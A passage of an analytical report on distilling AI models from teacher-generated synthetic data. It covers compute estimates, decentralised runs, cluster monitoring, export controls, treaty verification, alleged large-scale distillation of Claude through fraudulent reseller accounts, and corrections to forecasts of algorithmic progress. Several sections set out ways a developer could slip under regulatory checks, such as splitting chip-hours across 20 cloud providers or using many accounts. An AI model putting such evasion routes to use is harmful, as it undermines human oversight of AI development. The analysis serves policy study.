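| Training the student | 4.8 × 10^22 | 44,000 | 62 |

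Of these tasks, only training the teacher needs a very large cluster, and a developer who downloads an open model skips that step. The student is usually trained in one place too, but 62 chips fit in eight servers, so keeping them together hardly makes them easier to find.

Generation needs about 770 eight-chip servers, or roughly 6,200 chips. The developer could divide them among 20 sites with about 310 chips each, and the sites wouldn't need fast links between them. The chips would still appear in sales records or cloud accounts, and renting them would cost about $8.9 million at the price assumed earlier. But they are only about 0.04% of the world's AI computing capacity, which Epoch AI put at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

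### Decentralised runs so far

The best-documented case is a reinforcement-learning run by Prime Intellect, a company that coordinates computers owned by many people. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern et al., 2025) describes how a central cluster trained a 32-billion-parameter model while outside contributors around the world generated the rollouts. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing nodes.

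In each round, the central cluster took an average of 14 minutes to send out the model's latest parameters (62 gigabytes) through relay servers. The contributors' machines then made 16 attempts at each of 256 mathematics and coding problems, and the cluster used the results for eight updates. To avoid waiting, the cluster trained on earlier attempts while the machines made new ones with parameters at least two rounds old. In a trial with a smaller model, delays of up to four rounds did no measurable harm.

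Prime Intellect had no reason to trust the contributors, so it made each machine submit a compact fingerprint of the model's internal state at regular intervals in the text. A validator then ran the finished text through the model and compared fingerprints, which reveals whether a contributor has substituted a smaller or altered model. This check is up to 100 times faster than generating the text because the validator can process all the tokens together.

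Jaghouar and colleagues report that the contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as many FLOP as the training cluster. By the 2N and 6N rules, this would mean that only about 7% of the generated tokens reached training. The team discarded groups of attempts that all succeeded or all failed, but the ratio is high enough that it may partly reflect how they measured compute. The run improved the model only slightly, raising its score on AIME 2024 from 76.6 to 78.8, while its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. The starting model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so the run is better evidence that the arrangement works than that it produces stronger models.

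A second Prime Intellect project is closer to the running example. *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) describes how 1,253 GPUs produced four million reasoning traces in three days. DeepSeek-R1 wrote some of the traces so that developers could distil it into smaller models. At least 736 of the GPUs were data-centre chips in eight-chip servers. When the model did not fit on one server, the software split its layers across servers and passed intermediate results between them, which requires communication for every token. Three days on 1,253 GPUs is at most about 90,000 GPU-hours, roughly a fiftieth of what the running example needs.

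The company went back to a single site for its next large model, as Epoch AI notes. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model, which has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, on up to 512 H200 chips. A developer that can get a cluster apparently prefers it to scattered machines. Others have kept working on the scattered design. *ECHO-2* (2026) pairs a central learner with distributed rollouts, and *AuroraRL* (2026) reduces traffic by sending only the changes to the parameters, since most parameters stay the same from one update to the next.

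Developers have also begun to distribute pre-training. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that participants who could join and leave freely pre-trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, and that the model was broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that a model this large needed a single cluster.

In its analysis, published before that model was finished, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised pre-training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier models. The compute used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold at the frontier, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both rates held. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because it expects small projects to struggle to gather enough chips. Folding@home,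 the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

That forecast is less reassuring about generation, which needs far less compute than frontier training. Templar, the largest active network Epoch AI found, achieved about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second in training. If its chips were a third as efficient at generation, as assumed in the running example, and its machines had enough memory for the teacher, it could generate the example's 2 trillion tokens in about two months.

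Large companies instead spread training across their own linked data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says developers have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* disputes the usual view that large pre-training runs need a single site, and suggests companies could build smaller data centres wherever the grid has spare power. An analyst quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* says Microsoft has signed fibre contracts worth over $10 billion to connect its sites. These projects are easier to oversee than a network of volunteers because one company owns the buildings, and a regulator can ask it what they are used for.

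### Monitoring large clusters

Ord argues that a shift towards inference reduces the need for very large data centres, so governments will learn less about new models by monitoring the largest sites. His argument is about inference after release, but it applies at least as well to generating synthetic data, because nobody is waiting for an answer and the developer can put the chips wherever there is space and power.

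In the running example, however, the small number of chips is a bigger obstacle to monitoring than their dispersal. The revoked Executive Order 14110 required reports on clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. Even in one building, the 6,200 chips used for generation would have reached only 6% of that limit, and the 46,000 chips used to train the teacher in a month would also have stayed below it. Dispersal matters only under a much lower limit. If governments required reports on clusters of 1,000 chips, they would hear about one site with 6,200 chips but not about 20 sites with 310 each.

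Electricity use roughly indicates where chips are running. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, generation would draw about 9 megawatts, or about 430 kilowatts per site if split evenly across 20 sites. In his paper on hardware, Ansari notes that utilities already meter power at this level and that infrared imaging can find undeclared data centres by their heat. But neither method can distinguish AI from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and he found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms.

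Software can identify AI training more accurately with access to a data centre's internal records. Ansari cites classifiers that did so with 95% accuracy from signals such as power, network traffic and memory use. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to evade detection, and their accuracy falls when a developer divides training among several providers. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not flag synthetic data generation, because it would correctly label that work as inference.

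Cluster monitoring still helps detect frontier model training, including the training of most teachers. To cover synthetic data generation as well, a regulator would have to add up all the chips each company controls instead of looking at one building at a time. Cloud providers already record chip-hours, hardware and network layout for billing, so some of this information exists. Those records don't cover machines that companies own, so companies would have to declare those separately. Chip makers could check the declarations against their sales.

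### Customer checks by cloud firms

Cloud providers can also verify who is renting their chips, as banks verify account holders. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim in which a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a regulatory threshold. The provider wouldn't need to look at the customer's data or code.

Suppose cloud providers issue a warning when they estimate that a customer has used 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. A provider that rents a developer 4.4 million chip-hours and assumes the efficiency of a training run would estimate 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and issue a warning. The true figure is a third of that, since generation uses the chips less efficiently. If the developer splits the same chip-hours evenly among 20 providers, each would estimate 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP and none would issue a warning. Training can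 also be split among providers, but only with the methods and losses described above, whereas generation can be split with almost no loss.

Each provider still has its own customer's name, payment record and bill of about $440,000. The obvious fix is to combine these records across providers and identify the people who ultimately own each customer, so that related companies count as one customer. Ansari considers such checks technically straightforward for one provider and thinks the main difficulty is coordinating several, particularly across borders.

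Volunteer networks are harder to fit into this system because the machines belong to many people, none of whom supplies much compute. But INTELLECT-2 had a central training cluster, and one company scheduled the work and distributed the parameters, so a regulator could question that company. Jaghouar and colleagues call the central scheduler a limitation and plan to replace it with a decentralized system. The regulator's main point of contact would then be the operator of the training cluster.

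### Chip export controls

Export controls limit how many advanced chips a country can obtain. They are somewhat less effective at limiting data generation because it doesn't need fast links between servers, so a developer can use chips bought in small lots or left over from other projects. INTELLECT-2 could run inference on consumer graphics cards, though a teacher model as large as the one in the running example would be impractical to run on them.

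Chip controls still limit total compute, because spreading inference across sites helps a country use its chips more fully but doesn't add any. Generating a token takes the same number of FLOP wherever the teacher runs, and a company short of chips has to take the 4.4 million chip-hours from training or from serving customers.

Diversion and remote access are larger gaps, and both exist without distributed inference. Ansari writes that the American controls of 2022 and 2023 depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, detect resale through third countries and prevent restricted buyers from renting equivalent chips abroad. The controls do not give officials any of these abilities. American officials have proposed rules that would restrict cloud services for such buyers, which would make export controls more like customer checks. Researchers have proposed chips that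 stop working without a valid licence, which would help with diverted chips even if their owners scattered them widely.

### Treaty verification

Distributed inference poses the most serious problem for a treaty that limits training but permits inference. Generating training data involves the same arithmetic as answering customers, so an inspector who can reliably recognise training would still have to find out where the generated text goes.

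Low limits on training compute also make oversight harder. The strictest limit MIRI has proposed, 10^22 FLOP, is about what 13 H100s can do in 30 days, so inspectors would have to account for very small groups of chips even if no one had distributed the inference.

One solution is to limit or record all computation, so that it doesn't matter whether a chip is training or generating. Chips would need meters that their owners can't alter. According to Ansari, the H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed the counters for debugging, and software can access them. Another option is to seal the chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors all its instructions and data. He cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure metering and another 4 years to get it into enough chips. He concludes that the tools a treaty needs most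 are the least developed, and suggests aiming for seals that reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections, instead of tamper-proof chips.

If the meter counts everything, a cap low enough to prevent large-scale generation would also stop a popular service from answering its customers, so the treaty would need some way to approve legitimate inference. The fingerprints used in INTELLECT-2 might help because an operator could use them to prove which model wrote a given text, though not what the text was for.

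In a later paper, Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Commercial providers already run the underlying technology for 15 of them, but he finds none adequate against a state that operates the models itself. Most of these tools were built on the assumption that companies will cooperate, which is reasonable in domestic regulation but not in a treaty between rivals.

### Buying the teacher's answers

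All four instruments assume that the developer runs the teacher. A developer can instead buy the teacher's answers from its owner. The owner's chips then generate the answers, usually in data centres that regulators already know about.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude on a large scale. Together they allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges.

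| Company | Exchanges | What they targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning and alternatives to politically sensitive answers |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies got access through resellers, one of which controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Fortune (2026) described the alleged conduct as a violation of corporate law, but Anthropic's statement refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic also calls distillation itself a legitimate method.

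The attribution rests on Anthropic's word, because the company did not publish the underlying records. It says it matched internet addresses, payment patterns and request details to the three developers, in some cases to individual staff, and that other companies saw the same activity on their services. The totals also depend on how well Anthropic separated distillation from ordinary use, because the resellers mixed the two. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports the export controls that it says their conduct undermines.

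It is even less clear how much the answers helped. Anthropic claims that the three companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but it does not compare models trained with and without Claude's answers. The number of exchanges allows only a rough comparison with DeepSeek-AI's successful distillation of R1, which used about 800,000 examples. MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are about 16 times that number, and DeepSeek's alleged total is about a fifth of it. Thirteen million exchanges could therefore make a real difference to a model's skills, but the R1 examples were carefully selected, and many of the exchanges may have been short or useless for training.

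The compute is small. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens and Claude were the size of the example's teacher, 13 million exchanges would take about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 58,000 chip-hours, or 80 chips running for 30 days, and just over 1% of the generation compute in the running example. The limits on clusters and chip-hours discussed above would probably not catch this generation, which would run on Anthropic's chips anyway. Training the example's 8-billion-parameter student on the resulting 26 billion tokens would take only about 1,200 chip-hours.

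These figures weaken Anthropic's argument that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit distillation too. That is true of a company that uses Claude to write tasks for reinforcement learning, because its own model then has to attempt those tasks many times. It is much less true of a company that only fine-tunes a model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's other argument, that distillation lets companies get around export controls, is stronger. The controls restrict the sale of chips, but a company that buys answers benefits from chips that never left the seller's data centre.

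For this kind of distillation, limits on access probably matter more than limits on compute. The seller is well placed to apply them because it records every request. Limits on individual accounts would achieve little, since 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts average only about 670 each. Anthropic instead looks for coordinated activity, such as many accounts sending variations of one prompt targeting the same narrow skill. It has also tightened identity checks for the kinds of account most often abused, shares technical evidence with other AI companies and cloud providers, and is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training.

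Each of these measures has drawbacks. Resellers replace banned accounts, and Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Legitimate businesses also send large numbers of similar prompts, so strict detection will sometimes block them. Ansari points out that customer checks are harder for inference than for training, because providers must handle huge numbers of small automated requests instead of a few long jobs. Ansari adds that monitoring individual requests intrudes more on users' privacy.

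Access limits work better against larger purchases. Buying the running example's 2 trillion tokens in exchanges of 2,000 tokens would take a billion exchanges, 77 times as many as Anthropic attributes to MiniMax. A seller would find that hard to overlook, even across thousands of accounts. Purchases of fine-tuning data are easier to miss because a few hundred thousand good answers may be enough.

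No provider can limit access to a teacher model whose weights anyone can download. Contributors to SYNTHETIC-2 ran DeepSeek-R1 on their own machines and published its answers for others to train on, without needing anyone's permission. Limits on access to closed models can therefore protect only the abilities that open models lack.

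## How to correct a scaling-law forecast for distillation

A forecaster who predicts capability from training compute will overrate a distilled model's algorithms, because the total omits the teacher's compute. To correct this, the forecaster should separate frontier models from followers, add the compute used to generate the training data, and give results under more than one rule for assigning the teacher's compute to its students. Adding generation compute may change the estimated rate of progress only slightly. Followers' dependence on a stronger model probably matters more, but it is harder to express in FLOP.

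### How a teacher looks like a better algorithm

Forecasters usually measure an improvement in methods by the training compute it saves. If a new method reaches the same capability with a tenth of the compute, its efficiency gain is tenfold. Multiplying a model's actual compute by this gain gives its effective compute, the amount older methods would have needed. The yearly growth of the gain is usually called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls it software progress because better data also contribute.

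Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that the student in the running example performs as well as a model trained directly with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The student's efficiency gain then depends on which compute the forecaster counts.

| Compute counted | FLOP | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.8 × 10^22 | 10.4 times |
| Student's training and a tenth of generation (ten students share the data) | 2.1 × 10^23 | 2.4 times |
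| Student's training and all generation | 1.65 × 10^24 | 0.3 times |
| Student's training, all generation and the teacher's training | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.01 times |

A gain below 1 means that direct training would have taken less compute. The figure of 10.4 is correct for a developer who already has the data and wants to know how much compute another student will take. A forecaster would be wrong to read it as an improvement in training methods that any developer could apply to any model.

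DistilBERT is a small language model distilled from Google's BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, or 30 to 40 times less. But distillation required a trained BERT, so the two models together took about 3% more training compute than BERT alone, plus the compute used to run BERT as the teacher.

The error is most serious when the forecaster applies a student's gain to the frontier, because the developer of the most capable model has no better model to learn from. With a gain of 10.4, the forecaster would wrongly expect a planned run of 10^26 FLOP to perform like one of about 10^27. As Epoch AI notes, if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation can make existing capabilities available for less compute, but it doesn't give a 10^25 FLOP run capabilities beyond those.

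### A correction procedure

1. Separate frontier models from followers. A follower is a model whose developer could learn from a more capable one. Put doubtful cases in a third group and run the analysis with and without them.
2. For each model, record the teacher, the tokens generated (including discarded ones), the number of students that share the data and the teacher's own training compute. Where a developer hasn't published a figure, use a range.
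3. Choose a sharing rule that fits the question. To forecast how soon others can copy a capability, count what a copier would have to spend. To forecast the frontier, count generation and a share of any teacher built for the purpose.
4. Fit the relationship between capability and compute again with the new totals, and report the rate of progress under at least two rules.

The third group is necessary because a company may use a teacher it never mentions. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 advanced the state of the art when it was released, but Epoch AI's researchers suspect that OpenAI partly distilled it from GPT-4.5.

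Refitting matters because missing compute doesn't always distort the rate of progress. Let R be a model's full compute divided by its recorded compute. If R is the same for old and new models, every total is too low by the same factor and the yearly rate stays correct. If R grows, then

measured yearly gain = true yearly gain × yearly growth in R.

For example, suppose that models used no synthetic data two years ago and that today's typical model resembles one of the ten students that share a dataset. R has then risen from 1 to 4.3, or by a factor of 2.1 a year, so a measured gain of 6 times a year would mean a true gain of only 2.9 times a year. If today's typical model instead resembled phi-4, whose generation compute was about a quarter of its pre-training compute, R would have risen to 1.25 and the true gain would be 5.4 times a year. Epoch AI considers phi-4's share relatively extreme,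 so generation compute alone probably explains only a small part of measured progress.

Adding the teacher's FLOP to the student's also fails when a small amount of good data makes a large difference. Moonshot AI allegedly took 3.4 million exchanges from Claude. Generating them would take about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and a model the size of the teacher in the example. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained its model Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a thousand times more. Counting the exchanges would barely change the estimated efficiency gain, even if they had helped a lot. A forecaster therefore has to record access to a stronger teacher as a separate variable. The best way to measure its value would be to train the same student with and without the teacher's answers.

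### Three estimates of algorithmic progress

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3 to 60 times a year, partly because they measure different things. The three discussed here come from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025) and *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, December 2025).

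| Estimate | Compute measured | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute needed for a given next-token error | About 3 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute needed for a given combined benchmark score, estimated from frontier models | About 6 times |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | Least training compute yet used to reach a given benchmark score | 16 to 60 times |

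**Next-token error.** The 2024 study starts from the Chinchilla scaling law and replaces the model's size and data with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with time. It attributes a lower error at the same size and data to better methods. It counts a token written by a strong teacher the same as any other token, so better synthetic text would look like algorithmic progress. This effect is probably small because the study's data end in 2023, before synthetic text became common in training. The study also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is a larger weakness. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true rate of progress could therefore be much faster or up to nine times slower than estimated.

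**Combined benchmark scores.** Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(s × (C − d)),

where C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s sets how quickly scores rise. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and gives 50% when capability equals difficulty. The scale has no natural unit, but GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 a year.

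They then relate capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k within families of models trained in the same way gives an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate is highly uncertain, ranging from a factor of 1 to 50 a year depending on the family.

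Distillation can distort this estimate in two ways. It gives a model a higher b than its methods alone would, because F leaves out the teacher's compute. Distillation within a family can also lower k. Suppose a family's large model uses ten times the compute of its small one. With k = 0.18, their capabilities should differ by 0.41. If distillation from the large model raises the small model's capability by 0.1, the fitted k falls to 0.14. If b rises by 0.3 a year, the lower k increases estimated progress from a factor of 5 a year to a factor of 9, even though the methods are the same in both cases.

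The Llama 3.1 family shows how sensitive the result is to k. Its k is only 0.12, which gives a rate of a factor of 20 a year, compared with 4 or 5 for the two earlier Llama families. Ho and colleagues can't explain the low value and know of no distillation of the smaller Llama 3.1 models.

Ho and colleagues leave known distilled models out of their main analysis. Including them lowers the estimate from 6 times a year to about 5. This small difference is weak evidence that distillation hardly matters, because the main analysis probably also includes models that learned from other models. Developers often don't disclose distillation, and Ho and colleagues think many recent models learned from synthetic data.

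MIRI estimates the speed of catch-up, meaning how quickly others can match a capability after somebody first reaches it. For each of 13 score thresholds on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it takes the models that reached the threshold with less training compute than any before them and fits a line to their compute over time. On the median line, compute falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average gives a factor of 57, which MIRI rounds to 60.

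The higher figure depends heavily on one threshold, a score of 45, where the fitted line falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year. Without that threshold, the weighted average drops to about 25. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to score 45, using a very large amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less. As acknowledged in the MIRI post, algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. The line is still steep without Grok 3, though. The median is less sensitive to such cases.

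MIRI deliberately includes distilled models in its data. A developer trying to catch up can use whatever models already exist, so excluding distilled models would understate how fast capabilities spread. Including them makes sense for forecasting proliferation but, as MIRI also notes, makes the result unsuitable for forecasting the frontier. The estimated rate could also fall if companies restricted access to their best models, even if algorithms kept improving.

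Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a 40-fold reduction in compute per year. Some of that reduction may come from distillation from a teacher model, which Alibaba used for smaller Qwen3 models.

A commenter on the post gave other reasons the rate may be too high. Newer models may have trained more specifically for the benchmarks or seen their questions. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, while MIRI counts only training compute and takes their scores at the highest reasoning effort. Even so, the commenter and MIRI largely agreed about the near future. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached a score of about 66 in September 2025 with 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much, and the commenter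 predicted 3 × 10^23. Checking these predictions requires scores comparable with the 2025 index, because MIRI expected the mix of benchmarks to change.

MIRI's overall estimate for catch-up is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates that all come to 3 or 4 times a year. Their agreement is weak evidence because one concerns training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the price of using open models.

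Like distillation, scaling up an existing method can look like a steady stream of better algorithms, because some methods save more compute as training runs get larger. In small experiments described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A forecaster therefore shouldn't attribute all the progress left after other corrections to teacher models.

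### What the lag of open models can tell a forecaster

The lag between followers and the frontier is easier to observe than algorithmic progress, and a forecaster can use it without knowing anyone's training compute. If followers lag by L months, their capability today roughly matches the frontier's L months ago. Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index (ECI), a version of the scale in the Rosetta Stone study.

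| Comparison | Average or estimated lag |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models, October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models on furniture assembly, a visual test, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open and closed models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the first four figures. Epoch AI also reports the last figure, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The apparent increase from three to four months could reflect the timing of releases. The gap went from about 7 ECI points, according to Epoch AI, to 8 in 2026.

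*How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and found that public ones understate the gap between open models and the frontier by almost a factor of two. The private tests may overstate the gap somewhat, because people often run open models through outside providers whose versions perform worse. On cyber tasks, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

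Practical use is another check. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anyone did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. If so, followers have become more useful even though their average lag on Epoch AI's index did not shrink.

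Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Smaller companies might keep up through distillation, published research, hiring or more efficient training. A short lag alone doesn't show which of these causes are responsible, so it doesn't mean that followers have better algorithms.

Converting a lag into a rate of algorithmic progress can produce absurd numbers. According to Epoch AI, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 in January 2026, close to the 150 that GPT-5 scored in August 2025, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve about 170 times in a year. The same calculation against Grok 4, which scored 147 in July 2025 with an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, gives an improvement of more than 3,000 times. The compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok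 4 are speculative, and neither comparison includes any teacher's compute.

To forecast followers' progress, it is better to project the frontier and then subtract the lag. This also gives a sensible result if the frontier slows down. Followers would close the gap within a few months and then slow down too, unless they found improvements of their own. A forecast that simply extended MIRI's catch-up rate would instead show followers overtaking the models they had learned from.

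### Amplification and distillation at the frontier

Frontier developers have no better model to distill, but they may be able to make one temporarily. Ord describes a loop called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer starts with a model, M₀, and amplifies it by letting it think for much longer or try many approaches. The developer then trains a successor, M₁, to produce the amplified model's best answers directly. Amplifying M₁ should give still better answers, which are used to train M₂, and so on. Each successor starts at the level its predecessor could reach only with extra inference.

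The strongest evidence comes from AlphaGo Zero, which used search for amplification. Ord gives the results in Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| The best human players | Low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |

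AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. By then the network could no longer get much better at predicting its own search's choices. The 2,130-point gap between the first and last rows shows how much playing strength distillation had failed to transfer to the network. The network alone played at the level of a human professional, and it still needed search during each game to reach superhuman strength.

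For a language model, the loop can continue only if extra inference produces better answers than the model gives immediately and the developer can recognise those answers. The successor must also have enough capacity to learn them, and it must benefit from further amplification at least nearly as much as its predecessor did. Each round must take little enough time and compute to be worth repeating.

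Maths and code meet the first conditions best. Ord reproduces OpenAI's chart for its reasoning model o1, which shows accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rising with the compute used for thinking and for reinforcement learning. Developers can check final answers or run programs. In on-policy experiments by Bao and colleagues, same-size students nearly matched their expert and larger ones surpassed it, which suggests that one round can transfer skills well.

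None of this evidence shows gains over many rounds, and the loop can accelerate progress only if gains continue that long. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA. A forecaster who applied another factor of ten for every later round would be assuming that the gain repeats, which is still in dispute.

### Why the gains might stop

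Checking gets harder as the loop moves on to harder problems. Suppose a judge accepts every correct solution and one in six wrong ones, as the language model in Bansal and colleagues' tests may have done. If 20% of attempts are correct, 60% of the solutions it accepts will be correct. If only 5% are correct, that share falls to 24%, so the successor would learn mostly from wrong solutions. An exact checker avoids this problem.

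Ord suggests that the method could extend to fields without exact answers. A model might write many essays, edit each several times, then keep those it rates highest for originality and insight. This could work where judging is easier than writing. But the model's blind spots would affect both the essays and the ratings, and repeated rounds would reinforce those blind spots.

Even with a perfect checker, each round may help less than the last. If the first round gains g points and each later round gains a fixed fraction q of the previous round's gain, the total gain can never exceed g/(1 − q). With a first gain of 10 points, the limit is 20 points if q is 0.5 and 100 if q is 0.9. A forecaster needs results from at least three successive rounds to judge even roughly whether q is steady. Ord adds that the process might need ever larger models or years of engineering work.

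The third objection is that success on checkable tasks may not carry over to other work. In the INTELLECT-2 run, training on maths and coding lowered the model's score on following instructions. Ho and colleagues find a milder form of specialisation in commercial models. Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicts, and worse on one that requires identifying where photographs were taken. Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. A single capability score could therefore rise because of gains in maths and code while other skills barely improve.

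### What laboratories have disclosed

Several developers have described individual rounds that resemble Ord's loop. The clearest examples come from DeepSeek, which used R1 to help teach V3 and, in 2026, merged specialist models into V4. Training specialists amplifies skills through reinforcement learning as well as longer thinking, but the resulting skills are still combined in a single successor.

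The distillation that Google, Meta and Alibaba have described mainly produces smaller models, so it is better evidence about how distillation improves a company's smaller models than about how it affects the frontier. It shows that companies can use a large model to improve a smaller one, but not that they can then use the smaller one to produce a better large model.

These accounts omit the figures a forecaster needs most: the capability gained and the compute used in each successive round. Spending figures don't provide them either. Epoch AI says that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and related costs, including environments for reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive scores. Those environments may explain some progress that comes from neither a teacher nor a better algorithm.

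Secrecy also affects the timing of forecasts. Ord points out that a company could run several rounds internally before releasing anything. Outsiders would then see slow progress followed by a sudden jump, even if the gains inside the company had been gradual.

### How forecasting models treat teachers and inference

The simplest forecasts avoid the attribution error by ignoring compute. Ho and colleagues extrapolate frontier capability at 0.55 a year, which gives a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. Teachers, synthetic data and longer thinking all contribute to the past trend, so none needs a separate term. But the trend can't show what would happen if one of them ran out. The same method would have slightly underestimated progress after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived.

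Forecasters who use compute-based models have to decide how to treat distillation. Epoch AI's older *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts with an efficiency gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5 times) a year, taken from research on computer vision. It then adjusts this rate for differences between vision and more advanced AI. Distillation of language models can't have inflated the starting figure, but the user still has to decide whether the adjusted rate should include the benefits of teacher models.

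A third kind of model is used to study whether automated research could make AI progress accelerate by itself. This question is central to *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI explains that in the standard version, doubling cumulative research effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r. Progress can accelerate without more compute if r is above 1. Some versions also include the compute used for experiments, but Epoch AI knows of none that treats larger training runs as a source of software progress. Synthetic data would normally affect these models through the historical rate of progress used to estimate r.

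The attribution error could therefore reverse the forecast. Suppose cumulative research effort triples each year. A measured efficiency gain of 6 times a year then gives r = log 6/log 3, or 1.6. If growth in missing generation compute accounts for about half of that gain, as in the earlier example, the true rate is 2.9 times a year and r is just below 1. Epoch AI argues that replacing an older rate of 3 with its own estimate of 10 would raise r several-fold. But if research effort grows at the same pace in both cases, r would only about double, because it depends on the logarithm of the rate.

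| Approach | Teachers and synthetic data | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, trend in capability | Part of the past trend | Part of the past trend |
| Ho and colleagues, compute model | Leaves out known distilled models, then tests the effect of including them | Uses the highest score when a model has several |
| MIRI, catch-up rate | Keeps distilled models but counts only their own training | Uses the highest reasoning effort without counting its compute |
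| Ord, rule of thumb | No separate term | Counts ten times the inference as five times the pre-training |

The approaches that use the highest available score count extra inference compute as algorithmic progress. A newer model that generates ten times as many reasoning tokens will seem to need less training for the same result. A forecaster can reduce this error by comparing models at the same inference compute per answer, or by using a wide range of exchange rates between training and inference compute.

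### Variables to add

A corrected forecast should treat generation compute as an input that can grow. A forecast that only removes distilled models will miss the gains developers get by shifting compute from training to making better data. The starting values below are rough, and several come from a single case.

| Variable | Starting value | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Full compute divided by recorded compute (R) | 1.25, from phi-4, with a wide range | Developers reporting how much text they generated and discarded |
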